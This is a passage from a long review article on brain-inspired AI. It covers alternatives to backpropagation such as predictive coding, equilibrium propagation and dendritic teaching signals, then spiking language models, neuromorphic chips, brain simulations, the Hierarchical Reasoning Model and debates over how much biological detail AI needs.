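where hₖ is the activity of layer k. During learning, the output takes the correct value and the hidden activity shifts to reduce the total squared error. Each weight then changes in proportion to the remaining error at its receiving unit times the activity of its sending unit.

Suppose an input of 1 predicts a hidden activity of 1, and the hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of 0.5, so the predicted output is 0.5. The correct output is 1. With the output fixed at 1, E is lowest when the hidden activity is 1.2. The error is then 0.2 at the hidden unit and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 at the output. Backpropagation would give errors of 0.25 at the hidden unit and 0.5 at the output. The predictive coding errors are smaller but in the same proportion, and under some conditions the two methods make identical changes. The hidden unit still has to receive the output's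 error multiplied by the forward weight, so weight transport remains a problem unless the feedback connections learn to match the forward ones.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, works in networks that settle into a state of low energy, such as Hopfield's. The network settles once freely and once with its output nudged slightly towards the correct answer. Each weight changes by

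Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β)(sᵢsⱼ nudged − sᵢsⱼ free)

where s is a unit's activity and β is the strength of the nudge. This looks like the Boltzmann machine's rule, but it compares two nearby states instead of two noisy averages. As the nudge gets weaker, the result approaches the gradient that backpropagation would compute.

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation were limited to small problems for years. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple tasks. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) then combined the two methods to train a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet images. The network's top five predictions missed the correct category on 13.2% of images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

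This is a large advance, though their best version is hard to justify biologically because it compares a nudge towards the answer with a nudge away from it. A version that needed only one nudged state, with the direction chosen at random, was still competitive. Bartunov and colleagues raised another difficulty, arguing that settling is probably too slow for a brain that has to act in real time. Predictive coding partly avoids this problem because it can predict in a single forward pass and needs to settle only to learn.

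In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues argued that settling before learning is a principle of its own, not just an approximation of backpropagation. They called it prospective configuration, because the network first settles into the activity it should have after learning and then changes its weights to produce that activity. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing.

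Suppose the sight of the river sets one hidden unit to 1, which predicts a sound of 1 and a smell of 1, but the bear then gets the smell without the sound. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the sound, both to 0.9. The bear now expects a sound of 0.81 and a smell of 0.9, although its original prediction of the smell was correct. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first drops to 0.67, which makes the predicted smell too weak, so learning strengthens the weight to the smell. The bear then expects a sound of 0.92 and a smell of 0.99. It has learned less about the sound, but its expectation of the smell has fallen less than a sixth as much as its expectation of the sound, compared with more than half as much under backpropagation. Song's group found advantages of this kind when networks learned from few examples or in changing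 conditions, but their networks were small.

### Dendrites, bursts and forward-only learning

In another group of theories, the error and the forward signal arrive at different parts of the neuron. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, receives most of its forward input near the cell body and much of its feedback on apical dendrites, which reach up towards the brain's surface. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) simulated neurons that kept the two kinds of input apart and used the feedback to guide learning. The resulting weight changes resembled those of backpropagation. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists other ways to stop feedback from disturbing the forward signal, including weak feedback connections and separate inputs that predict the feedback and cancel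 it. According to the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), by August 2026 a learning rule based on dendrites had trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on small image datasets but not on all of ImageNet.

Feedback on the apical dendrites can turn a single spike into a burst of several. In 2021, Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed that neurons use this to send two messages along one axon. The number of events, whether single spikes or bursts, carries the forward signal, and the share that are bursts carries the error. If a neuron normally bursts in 20% of its events, a rise to 30% could mean "strengthen" and a fall to 10% could mean "weaken". This would allow errors of both signs without separate phases.

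Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 sends no errors backward. It makes one forward pass with real data and one with false data, such as an image of a 7 with the label 3. Each layer learns to have high "goodness" for real data and low goodness for false data. Goodness is typically the sum of the layer's squared activities, so activities of 1 and 2 give a goodness of 5. The layer then scales its activities to a standard length before passing them on, so that the next layer can't use the previous layer's goodness to tell real data from false. Forward-forward learns digits well, but early layers get no feedback from later ones, and Lin and colleagues note that forward-only methods often perform noticeably worse than backpropagation.

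### Looking for error signals in animals

*Frozen algorithms* contrasts a tennis coach's mark out of ten for a serve with feedback on each part of the serve. The mark alone leaves the player to work out what to change. Dopamine works like the mark, sending much the same signal to many neurons at once. Learning from one shared signal gets slower as a network grows, because it becomes harder to tell how much each neuron contributed, so researchers have looked for feedback that differs between neurons.

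The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, has long been a good candidate for a brain area that learns from error signals. Each of its Purkinje cells receives input from a single climbing fibre, which many theories treat as an error signal. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* found that 82% of these cells were more active after a mouse's mistakes than after its rewards. But in the classic theories, the error directly changes one layer of synapses, so the cerebellum needs nothing like backpropagation. For the cortex, *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reported that activity in a late visual area looked like the errors of a predictive network. This evidence is indirect because it depends on how well a model fits the activity of many neurons.

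An error signal is hard to recognise without knowing which way each neuron's activity should change, and for ordinary behaviour nobody knows this. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) set the directions themselves. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and used their activity to control a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. Six mice learned the task, mostly by reducing activity in the second group.

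Francioni and colleagues imaged each neuron's apical dendrite and a point near its cell body. The two usually became active together, so the researchers predicted the strength of each dendrite's response from that of its cell body and measured how far the actual response differed. When the pattern moved towards the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons responded more strongly than when it moved away. The dendrites of the unhelpful neurons did the opposite. This happened in all six mice and remained when the researchers compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions. A single shared signal would have affected both groups in the same way.

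They then used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn. In an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences report on the study's publication in Nature in February 2026, senior researcher Mark Harnett called the study the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

The evidence for different signals is good, but it is less clear that they drive learning. The signals were weak, and the 2025 preprint reports that the dendrites predicted whether a mouse was about to succeed with only 57% accuracy. They tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas backpropagation sends the size of the error. Suppressing the dendrites may also have interfered with more than the teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may partly reflect what the neurons are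 computing at that moment, and that nobody yet knows where the signals come from.

Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, make that alternative more plausible. They trained mice to lick a left or right spout after a tone, then moved both spouts so that the left one blocked the old path to the right one. The mice then aimed right but hit the left spout on 42% of right-hand trials, up from 6%. They tried again for the right spout after 54% of these mistakes. Some apical dendrites in the frontal cortex were strongly active when the mice tried again but not when they gave up, although the mistake was the same. A pure error signal should have appeared in both cases. The dendrites may have been helping to guide the second lick, though a mouse that gives up may also learn less from its mistake.

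### Gradients, another principle, or the wrong question

Bartunov and colleagues argue that people learn many complex tasks that evolution never prepared them for, so the brain must have a powerful general learning algorithm. Backpropagation is the best-tested candidate, which is the main reason to think the brain approximates its gradients. The brain must do so in a weak sense, because any rule that steadily reduces an error follows the gradient to some extent, even trial and error with a single reward. A very small change in the weights reduces the error only if it points within 90° of the steepest way down. The claim is therefore informative only if it specifies how closely the brain follows the gradient. A very small step 60° from the steepest direction reduces the error half as much as a step of the same size in that direction, and one at 89° reduces it less than 2% as much.

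If the brain approximates gradients, engineers using ordinary chips have little to gain from copying it, since backpropagation gives them the exact gradient with little computation. Developers still use backpropagation to train the leading AI models, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* attributes its dominance partly to hardware that multiplies large tables of numbers quickly and has enough memory to store the activity of every layer. Approximations could be more useful on analogue circuits that physically settle into a stable state, or when many chips have to train different layers at once. Equilibrium propagation suits such circuits in principle, but Kerjan and colleagues ran their ImageNet network on ordinary graphics chips and say it is unclear whether specialised hardware could run it efficiently.

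If the brain uses another principle, such as prospective configuration, engineers might be able to build systems that learn from fewer examples and lose less of what they already know when they learn something new. ImageNet is a poor test of this because networks train on the same mixed collection of images many times, which suits backpropagation. Learning tasks one after another would be a fairer test, but the evidence so far comes from networks far smaller than today's language models.

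Other researchers doubt that the question has one answer. The cerebellum, the striatum and the cortex may well learn in different ways, and a gradient exists only relative to some measure of error, which nobody has found for the brain as a whole. On this view, engineers would learn more from what each part of the brain optimizes than from how its synapses change. This view seems right for the whole brain, but a brain-computer interface can make the question precise for a few neurons, because the experimenter sets the goal. Francioni and colleagues could therefore check whether the feedback to two groups of neurons had opposite signs. They did not show that each neuron's feedback was proportional to its effect on the error, which backpropagation requires.

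## What has adding more biological detail achieved?

Adding biological detail to artificial neurons has saved energy on some tasks and produced useful models of real nervous systems, but it has seldom made AI more capable. Researchers have worked most on spikes, which the standard artificial neuron replaces with a single number.

### Networks that spike

In a spiking neural network, units exchange timed pulses instead of continuous values. The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Ting Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, uses this version:

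u(t) = 0.95 v(t−1) + x(t)

Here x is the input, v is the voltage left over from the previous step, and u is the new voltage. If u is at least 1, the unit fires and its voltage drops to 0. Otherwise it keeps u for the next step.

| Step | Input | New voltage | Spike | Voltage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | no | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.78 | no | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.14 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
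| 5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | no | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.06 | yes | 0 |

The last two inputs trigger a spike only because they arrive close together. If they were ten steps apart, the voltage would leak to 0.54 before the second arrived, and the second would raise it to only 0.74. A steady input of 0.05 or less never makes the unit fire, because the leak keeps up with it. The unit therefore has a short memory and is sensitive to timing, unlike the standard unit.

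Spiking networks are hard to train because spikes, like the outputs of the early threshold units, give backpropagation no useful slope. The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network still sends real spikes forward, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Liu's is

slope = 1 / (1 + 4(u − 1)²)

This substitute slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.84 at a voltage of 0.78, and 0.03 at −2, so learning mostly affects units that nearly fired or only just did. It isn't the true slope, but it usually points in a useful direction. A second difficulty is speed, because each voltage depends on the one before and a computer has to work through the steps in order, as in other recurrent networks.

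### Spiking language models

Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list combining spikes with large pretrained models as one of four critical challenges for brain-inspired AI. For *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the training problem by starting with an already trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation and trained it on another 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then converted the activities inside the model into whole numbers of spikes.

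For example, if the threshold is 0.5, an activity of 2.6 is 5.2 times the threshold and becomes 5 spikes. In binary, 5 is 101, so a suitable chip could send it as one spike in the first step, counting as 1, and another in the third, counting as 4. An ordinary graphics chip (GPU) keeps it as the number 5. Converting activity to spike counts this way is close to rounding, which engineers already use so that models need less computation to run. Pan and colleagues removed the leak because it made training more complex and less stable, so little of the biological neuron's behaviour over time remains.

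Adding spikes lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.0% to 68.8%. The new attention mechanism lowered scores more. Even without spikes, the model scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2% for Qwen.

SpikingBrain's best-known result is that it starts answering over 100 times faster than Qwen when the input is 4 million tokens long. The speedup comes from its attention mechanism, not its spikes. Pan and colleagues extrapolated the 4-million-token result because they could not run Qwen on an input that long. At 1 million tokens, they measured a speedup of 26.5 times.

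The spikes were meant to save energy. Pan and colleagues estimated that 1.13 spikes per activity, at 0.03 picojoules each, would use 0.034 picojoules, compared with 1.5 picojoules for a standard 16-bit multiplication and addition. That would save 97.7% of the energy, or 85.2% compared with 8-bit arithmetic. But the estimate covers only the arithmetic and, as they acknowledge, assumes idealised hardware.

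In the successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted the newer Qwen3-4B. Their model averaged 66.3% on eight tests, compared with 69.6% for the base version of Qwen3-4B. They also came closer to real hardware by designing a circuit for the spiking calculations and simulating it in detail. The simulated circuit used 161 milliwatts, compared with 310 for an 8-bit design, and took up 71% less area. Lower power may not mean lower energy use, however, because the spiking circuit receives each number as a series of steps. If a calculation takes more than about twice as long as on the 8-bit design, the spiking circuit uses more energy. For ordinary GPUs, the group built a separate version without spikes.

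*BiSpikCLM* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter spiking model, whose units send only 0s and 1s, even within attention. It learned partly by imitating an ordinary model. With 1.3 billion parameters, it scored 42.2% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 49.7% for OPT-1.3B, which Meta had released four years earlier. But by the paper's figures, it used only 10.6% as much energy as OPT-1.3B. Halving the number of time steps reduced that to 5.9% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

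*Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Its 1-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6%, against 44.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reportedly used 17% as much energy. But averages can obscure poor results on individual tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of the spiking model scored 37.8%, the same score a program would get by answering "no" every time.

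Liu's comparison is more informative because both models were trained from scratch on the same text and ran on the same hardware. The spiking model had 194 million parameters, and the comparison model, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, had 201 million. Liu measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. The spiking model averaged 8.90 and the GPT-2 model 8.27. On five other tests, neither model was clearly more accurate.

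About 90% of the values from the spiking model's first stage were zero, but an ordinary GPU still multiplied all the zeros, so the model produced 22.8 tokens per second instead of 91.5 and used roughly three times as much energy per token. Liu's model also keeps a stream of continuous values and ordinary attention alongside the spikes, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spiking.

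### Chips that imitate nervous systems

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers hope that copying its hardware will make computers use less energy. Oliver Rhodes, who works on such machines at the University of Manchester, describes two principles in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026): processors stay idle until a spike arrives, and memory sits close to where it is used, because moving data takes energy.

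Neuromorphic engineering began with Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Mead noticed that a transistor that is nominally off still leaks a tiny current, which grows exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. He and his student Misha Mahowald used such transistors to build a silicon retina. Each pixel output the difference between the light it received and the average around it, so an evenly lit surface produced almost no signal.

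Engineers later developed this into the event camera, whose pixels send a signal only when their brightness changes. It reacts within microseconds, copes with scenes that have both very bright and very dark areas, and produces little data when nothing moves. Companies sell event cameras for industry and robotics. Here biological detail did improve ability, though in a sensor rather than in a system that learns or reasons.

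In 2017, Intel released Loihi, a research chip with about 131,000 spiking neurons. Peter Blouw and colleagues at Applied Brain Research, a company that makes software for such chips, measured how much energy different devices used to check a short stretch of speech for one spoken phrase. Each device ran a small two-layer network, with about the same accuracy.

| Device | Energy per check, above idle |
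|---|---|
| Desktop GPU | 29.8 millijoules |
| Ordinary processor | 6.3 millijoules |
| Small GPU for robots | 5.6 millijoules |
| Low-power AI chip (Movidius) | 1.5 millijoules |
| Loihi | 0.27 millijoules |

Loihi used about 110 times less energy than the desktop GPU, but only about five times less than the Movidius chip, which is a fairer comparison because it was also designed for low power. The devices also handled one input at a time. That suits a product that waits for its owner to speak, but it leaves most of a GPU unused, because GPUs are built to process many inputs together.

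In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed several years of results with the Loihi chip. Ordinary feedforward networks gained little or nothing from it. The large savings came from networks with feedback, sparse activity or precisely timed spikes, on problems such as searching for a good solution under many constraints. Language models may benefit a little too. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter model to Loihi 2, its successor. Their preliminary results suggested up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU, using half the energy.

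IBM's chips help separate the effects of Rhodes's two principles. Its 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million spiking neurons and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Its 2023 successor, NorthPole, kept memory beside the processors but replaced spikes with ordinary low-precision arithmetic. On a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar manufacturing technology. Engineers can therefore get much of the energy saving just by placing memory beside the processors.

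Manchester's SpiNNaker, which reached a million processor cores in 2018, is mainly a tool for simulating brains. Researchers have repeatedly tested it on a model of a small patch of cortex with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses:

- In 2018 Sacha van Albada and colleagues had to run SpiNNaker 20 times slower than real time to get accurate results. It used about as much energy per synaptic event as a conventional computer cluster at its most economical setting.
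- In 2020 Rhodes and colleagues reorganised the calculation and ran the model in real time, which nobody had done before. SpiNNaker now used a tenth of the energy of conventional clusters, though about the same as modern GPUs.
- By 2022 Anno Kurth and colleagues had run the same model faster than real time on a single conventional machine with recent processors.

A measured advantage can therefore disappear when either side improves its software or buys newer chips. The newest neuromorphic systems are much larger. Intel's Hala Point, installed in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced a system with over 2 billion. These neurons are simple leaky integrate-and-fire circuits, so the totals are a poor guide to how the machines compare with an animal's brain.

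### Dendrites and cell types

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London studied how much the standard unit loses by leaving out dendrites. They used a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex and fed it random patterns of spikes at its synapses. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well.

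Most of the difficulty in imitating the neuron model came from the NMDA receptor, the channel behind much long-term potentiation. The channel needs the cell to be excited already before it passes current, so neighbouring inputs on a branch can strengthen one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

The deep networks imitated a simulated neuron rather than recordings from a living cell, and part of their computation went into reconstructing how the cell's voltage changes over time. The result is often summarised as "one neuron equals a deep network", which goes too far. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues built a unit with its own slowly fading memories and two stages of summing. It matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the deep networks had needed millions.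 The deep-network result also doesn't show that the brain uses all this complexity, since a system can be hard to predict without computing anything useful.

There is some evidence that dendrites compute. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported electrical spikes in the dendrites of human cortical neurons. These spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank when it was stronger. In their model, this response lets a single neuron compute "exclusive or", which no single threshold unit can do.

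Adding dendrites to artificial networks has so far mainly reduced the number of parameters they need. In 2025 Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi built networks in which each unit has several branches, each receiving only a few of the unit's inputs. On small images of digits, clothes and objects, these networks matched or beat ordinary ones while using far fewer parameters. Nobody has shown a similar benefit in a large language model.

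Researchers have also built networks that follow Dale's principle, with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. Such networks used to learn poorly, but according to Etter, they can now learn as efficiently as ordinary networks if the inhibitory units keep the excitatory signals centred and on a standard scale. This makes them better models of the cortex, but engineers gain nothing by switching to them.

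### Simulated brains and wiring maps

The Blue Brain Project tried to add nearly all the biological detail at once. Henry Markram started it in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, with the long-term aim of simulating a whole brain. In 2009 he said that a detailed artificial human brain could exist within ten years.

In 2015 the project published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons of 207 types and 37 million synapses. Experimenters had measured only a small share of the connections between these types, so the group predicted the rest using rules based partly on where axons and dendrites came close enough to touch. The simulation reproduced the results of several experiments that the group had not used to build it. For example, changing the calcium level switched the simulated tissue between synchronised bursts and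 irregular activity.

Critics asked what researchers could learn from the simulation, since it performed no task and had no input from eyes or whiskers to give its activity meaning. The project later simulated 4.2 million neurons, but ended in December 2024 without simulating a whole mouse brain. It gave neuroscientists software, data and a detailed model to experiment on, but AI developers have not adopted any of its methods.

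Researchers have learned more from fruit fly models with much simpler neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by making nearly every neuron an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and used each cell's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited other neurons. They had to fit only one number, the overall strength of a synapse.

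Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons caused activity to spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons in between were needed for feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions tested. The model leaves out chemical modulation and direct electrical contacts between cells, so it may be less accurate for behaviour that depends on hunger or mood.

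Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed and used gradient descent to find the unknown values, such as synapse strengths, that let the network estimate motion in film clips. The trained model's activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies and correctly indicated which cells detect motion. Both fly models are gains in understanding, not attempts to outperform engineered networks, and the second depended on methods from AI.

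The newest simulations are faster or larger. In 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain on 12 Loihi 2 chips, orders of magnitude faster than on a conventional computer, and found that the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. That November, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This shows that computers can now handle a cortex of that size, but no complete wiring diagram of a mouse cortex exists yet, so the team could not copy its connections one by one as Shiu's group did for the fly.

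### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Some designs imitate the brain's large-scale organisation instead of its individual cells. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) based their network on the observation that higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones. It has two modules that feed back into themselves. The fast module updates at every step and works out details. The slow module updates only after the fast one has taken several steps, and its new state then gives the fast one a fresh starting point.

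The model has 27 million parameters and reportedly scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. The result attracted millions of views online.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then examined the model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that its score of 32% on hidden puzzles was impressive for its size, although it scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the team replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of the original model without any tuning. Even that gap may not be due to the hierarchy, since the two-module version used more computation.

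The model also feeds its answer back in and tries to improve it, and this mattered much more. Allowing one such revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds instead of one doubled the score. Much of this benefit remained when the trained model got only one attempt at each puzzle, so revising during training seems to have improved what it learned.

ARC Prize also found that the model learned mostly from the example grids of the puzzles it would later be tested on. Trained only on these, it scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. The model identifies each puzzle by a code number and learns during training which rule belongs to which number. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle it has not trained on, so the word "reasoning" overstates what it does.

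Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces the two modules with one network of 7 million parameters. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 paper awards and reported that the model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model solved 87.4% of difficult sudoku puzzles, compared with 82.4% for a version with two separate networks.

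Restoring another feature of the original model reduced accuracy far more. Wang and colleagues had sent the error back through only the last step of each module. This saves memory, and they considered it more biologically plausible than going back through every step. With this method, the Tiny Recursive Model solved only 56.5% of the sudoku puzzles.

The smaller model shares some of its predecessor's weaknesses. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 attempts raised the model's score by 10.75 points, and that the model solved nothing when the correct code was replaced with a blank or random one. Large language models now score much higher on ARC-AGI-1, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reaching about 90% in December 2025.

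*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise reports that the original model's gains may come largely from repetition rather than hierarchy. As ARC Prize points out, engineers had already used repetition in the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers and colleagues introduced in 2018. It also passed its results through the same network repeatedly and learned when to stop. Repetition could still count as a biological idea, since the brain is full of feedback loops.

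## How much biological detail does AI need?

AI seems to need no further biological detail to prove theorems or write software. The case for adding more is stronger in robotics, learning from few examples and saving energy, though even in these areas engineers have made much of their progress by other means. Researchers who want AI to learn from the brain also disagree about what to copy.

### Copying the algorithm

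In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues argued that AI researchers should look for designs that resemble the human brain. There are vastly many possible designs for a human-level AI, probably very few of them work, and the brain is the only proof that such an intelligence is possible. But because engineers care only about what works, the argument continued, they should copy the brain's algorithms and ignore the cells that carry them out.

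Hassabis and colleagues also advised researchers to keep working on an algorithm, and to work harder on it, if it performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain. In 1970 that advice would have kept people working on neural networks, but it would equally have justified decades of work on Hebb's rule, which has never trained a leading AI model by itself.

The first premise, that working designs are rare, looks weaker than it did in 2017. Convolutional networks and transformers have very different designs, yet they recognise images about equally well when given enough data and computing power. Working designs for vision therefore can't be very rare, though they may still be rare for abilities that AI lacks, such as learning steadily over a lifetime.

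Blake Richards of McGill University argues for studying brains because brains and AI share problems, even if they solve them differently. In one of the personal statements that Fellous and colleagues collected from participants in a 2025 workshop, he writes that both have to deal with credit assignment, control and representation, just as birds and aircraft both have to deal with lift and friction. People who think AI can ignore the brain often use the same comparison to make the opposite case, pointing out that aircraft don't flap their wings.

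The history of aviation partly supports both sides. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wright brothers built gliders whose wings twisted. But they worked out the shape of the wings from their own wind tunnel measurements. In 1941 Orville Wright said he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, where you notice the important moves only once you know the trick. Wilbur's letter makes Orville's claim hard to accept completely, but the comparison is very close to Gershman's point that researchers recognise an algorithm in the brain only if they already have some idea of what to look for.

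In 2023 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and 26 colleagues argued that the comparison with aircraft fails for another reason. Many AI researchers want to match people, whereas aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds. Anyone who wanted a machine to fly through a dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study birds closely. This is a good reply, but it means that the amount of biological detail AI needs depends on the task, and a program that proves theorems may need less.

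### Copying as little as possible

Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning began with experiments on animals, yet in 2019 he warned against building much into AI. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues from the fact that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Building researchers' own knowledge into a program usually helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge can hinder later progress. Two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computing power grows, so they work much better in the long run. For example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess.

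In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton was mainly criticising the use of people's ideas about how they think, not discoveries about neurons. He mentioned convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision networks still used. The lesson therefore doesn't rule out borrowing from the brain, but it implies that a borrowed idea will last only if it keeps working as computing power grows.

That prediction fits the history fairly well. Adjustable connections and learning from prediction errors have lasted, while AlexNet's response normalisation, which imitated inhibition between neurons, soon disappeared. Given 300 million training images, networks could also do without most of the layout that convolution had taken from the cortex. But a borrowed idea can be very valuable for years before more computing makes it unnecessary. Nobody was training on 300 million images in 2012, when a convolutional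 network persuaded most computer vision researchers to take deep learning seriously.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. He pointed out that people had designed convolution to recognise an object wherever it appears, so human ingenuity had only moved from designing features to designing architectures. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Much of the growth in AI computing since then has come from companies spending more, which makes efficiency more important than Sutton's essay suggests.

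Sutton has doubts about large language models, which many people treat as the best proof of his bitter lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they imitate people, have no real goals and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. They use enormous computing power, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. He added that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

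Sutton shares the neuroscientists' interest in animals, but he wants machines to learn to do what a squirrel can do rather than copy its wiring. His complaint that language models only imitate is less convincing than it was. Developers now train them with much more reinforcement learning, and the models have produced mathematical proofs that no person had written down.

### Copying what evolution built in

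Zador argued for innate structure in 2019 on the grounds that a young animal has too little time to learn everything it can do. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind. Such abilities come from wiring specified by the animal's genes, so much of the learning happened through evolution. AI researchers are therefore wrong to compare a network's training with an animal's lifetime.

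The human genome is too small to contain a complete wiring diagram of the brain. Zador assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so listing the target of every synapse takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 × 10⁹ bits in total. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its wiring diagram would fit in its genome.

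| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 100 billion |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | 100 trillion |
| Bits to name one target | about 8 | about 37 |
| Bits to list all the wiring | about 58,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits in the genome | about 200 million | about 6 billion |

The worm's genome has more than enough room to list every connection between its neurons, and individual worms have nearly the same wiring. The human genome is about 600,000 times too small for such a list, so it can only contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect cells of this type to nearby cells of that type". Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects it helps, because rules short enough to fit are likely to be useful in many situations.

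The same numbers can also support the opposite conclusion, that a great deal is left to learning. If the genome can't specify most of the connections, chance and experience must settle them. The calculation shows that innate structure must be compressible, but the evidence for how much of it there is comes from the colts and the mice.

Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. They compressed a network's weights into a much smaller "genome" and used it to generate a new network. Before any training of its own, the new network could perform almost as well as the original, even when the genome was orders of magnitude smaller than the original weights. On the harder problems, it also learned related tasks better.

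In an October 2026 paper, Zador, Fellous and colleagues want to turn this into a way of building AI. Developers normally start a new model with random weights. Zador's group instead proposes searching for compact sets of rules that grow a network with a useful structure already in place. The difficulty is that a search resembling evolution would have to grow and test a very large number of candidate networks.

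A common reply is that AI already has a substitute for evolution. Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI, responded to Sutton's interview by calling pretraining "our crappy evolution". A language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text before it learns from rewards, so, like a colt, it doesn't start from nothing. Developers also reuse pretrained models, much as an animal inherits what its ancestors' evolution produced. Pan and colleagues, for example, built their spiking language model from an existing one.

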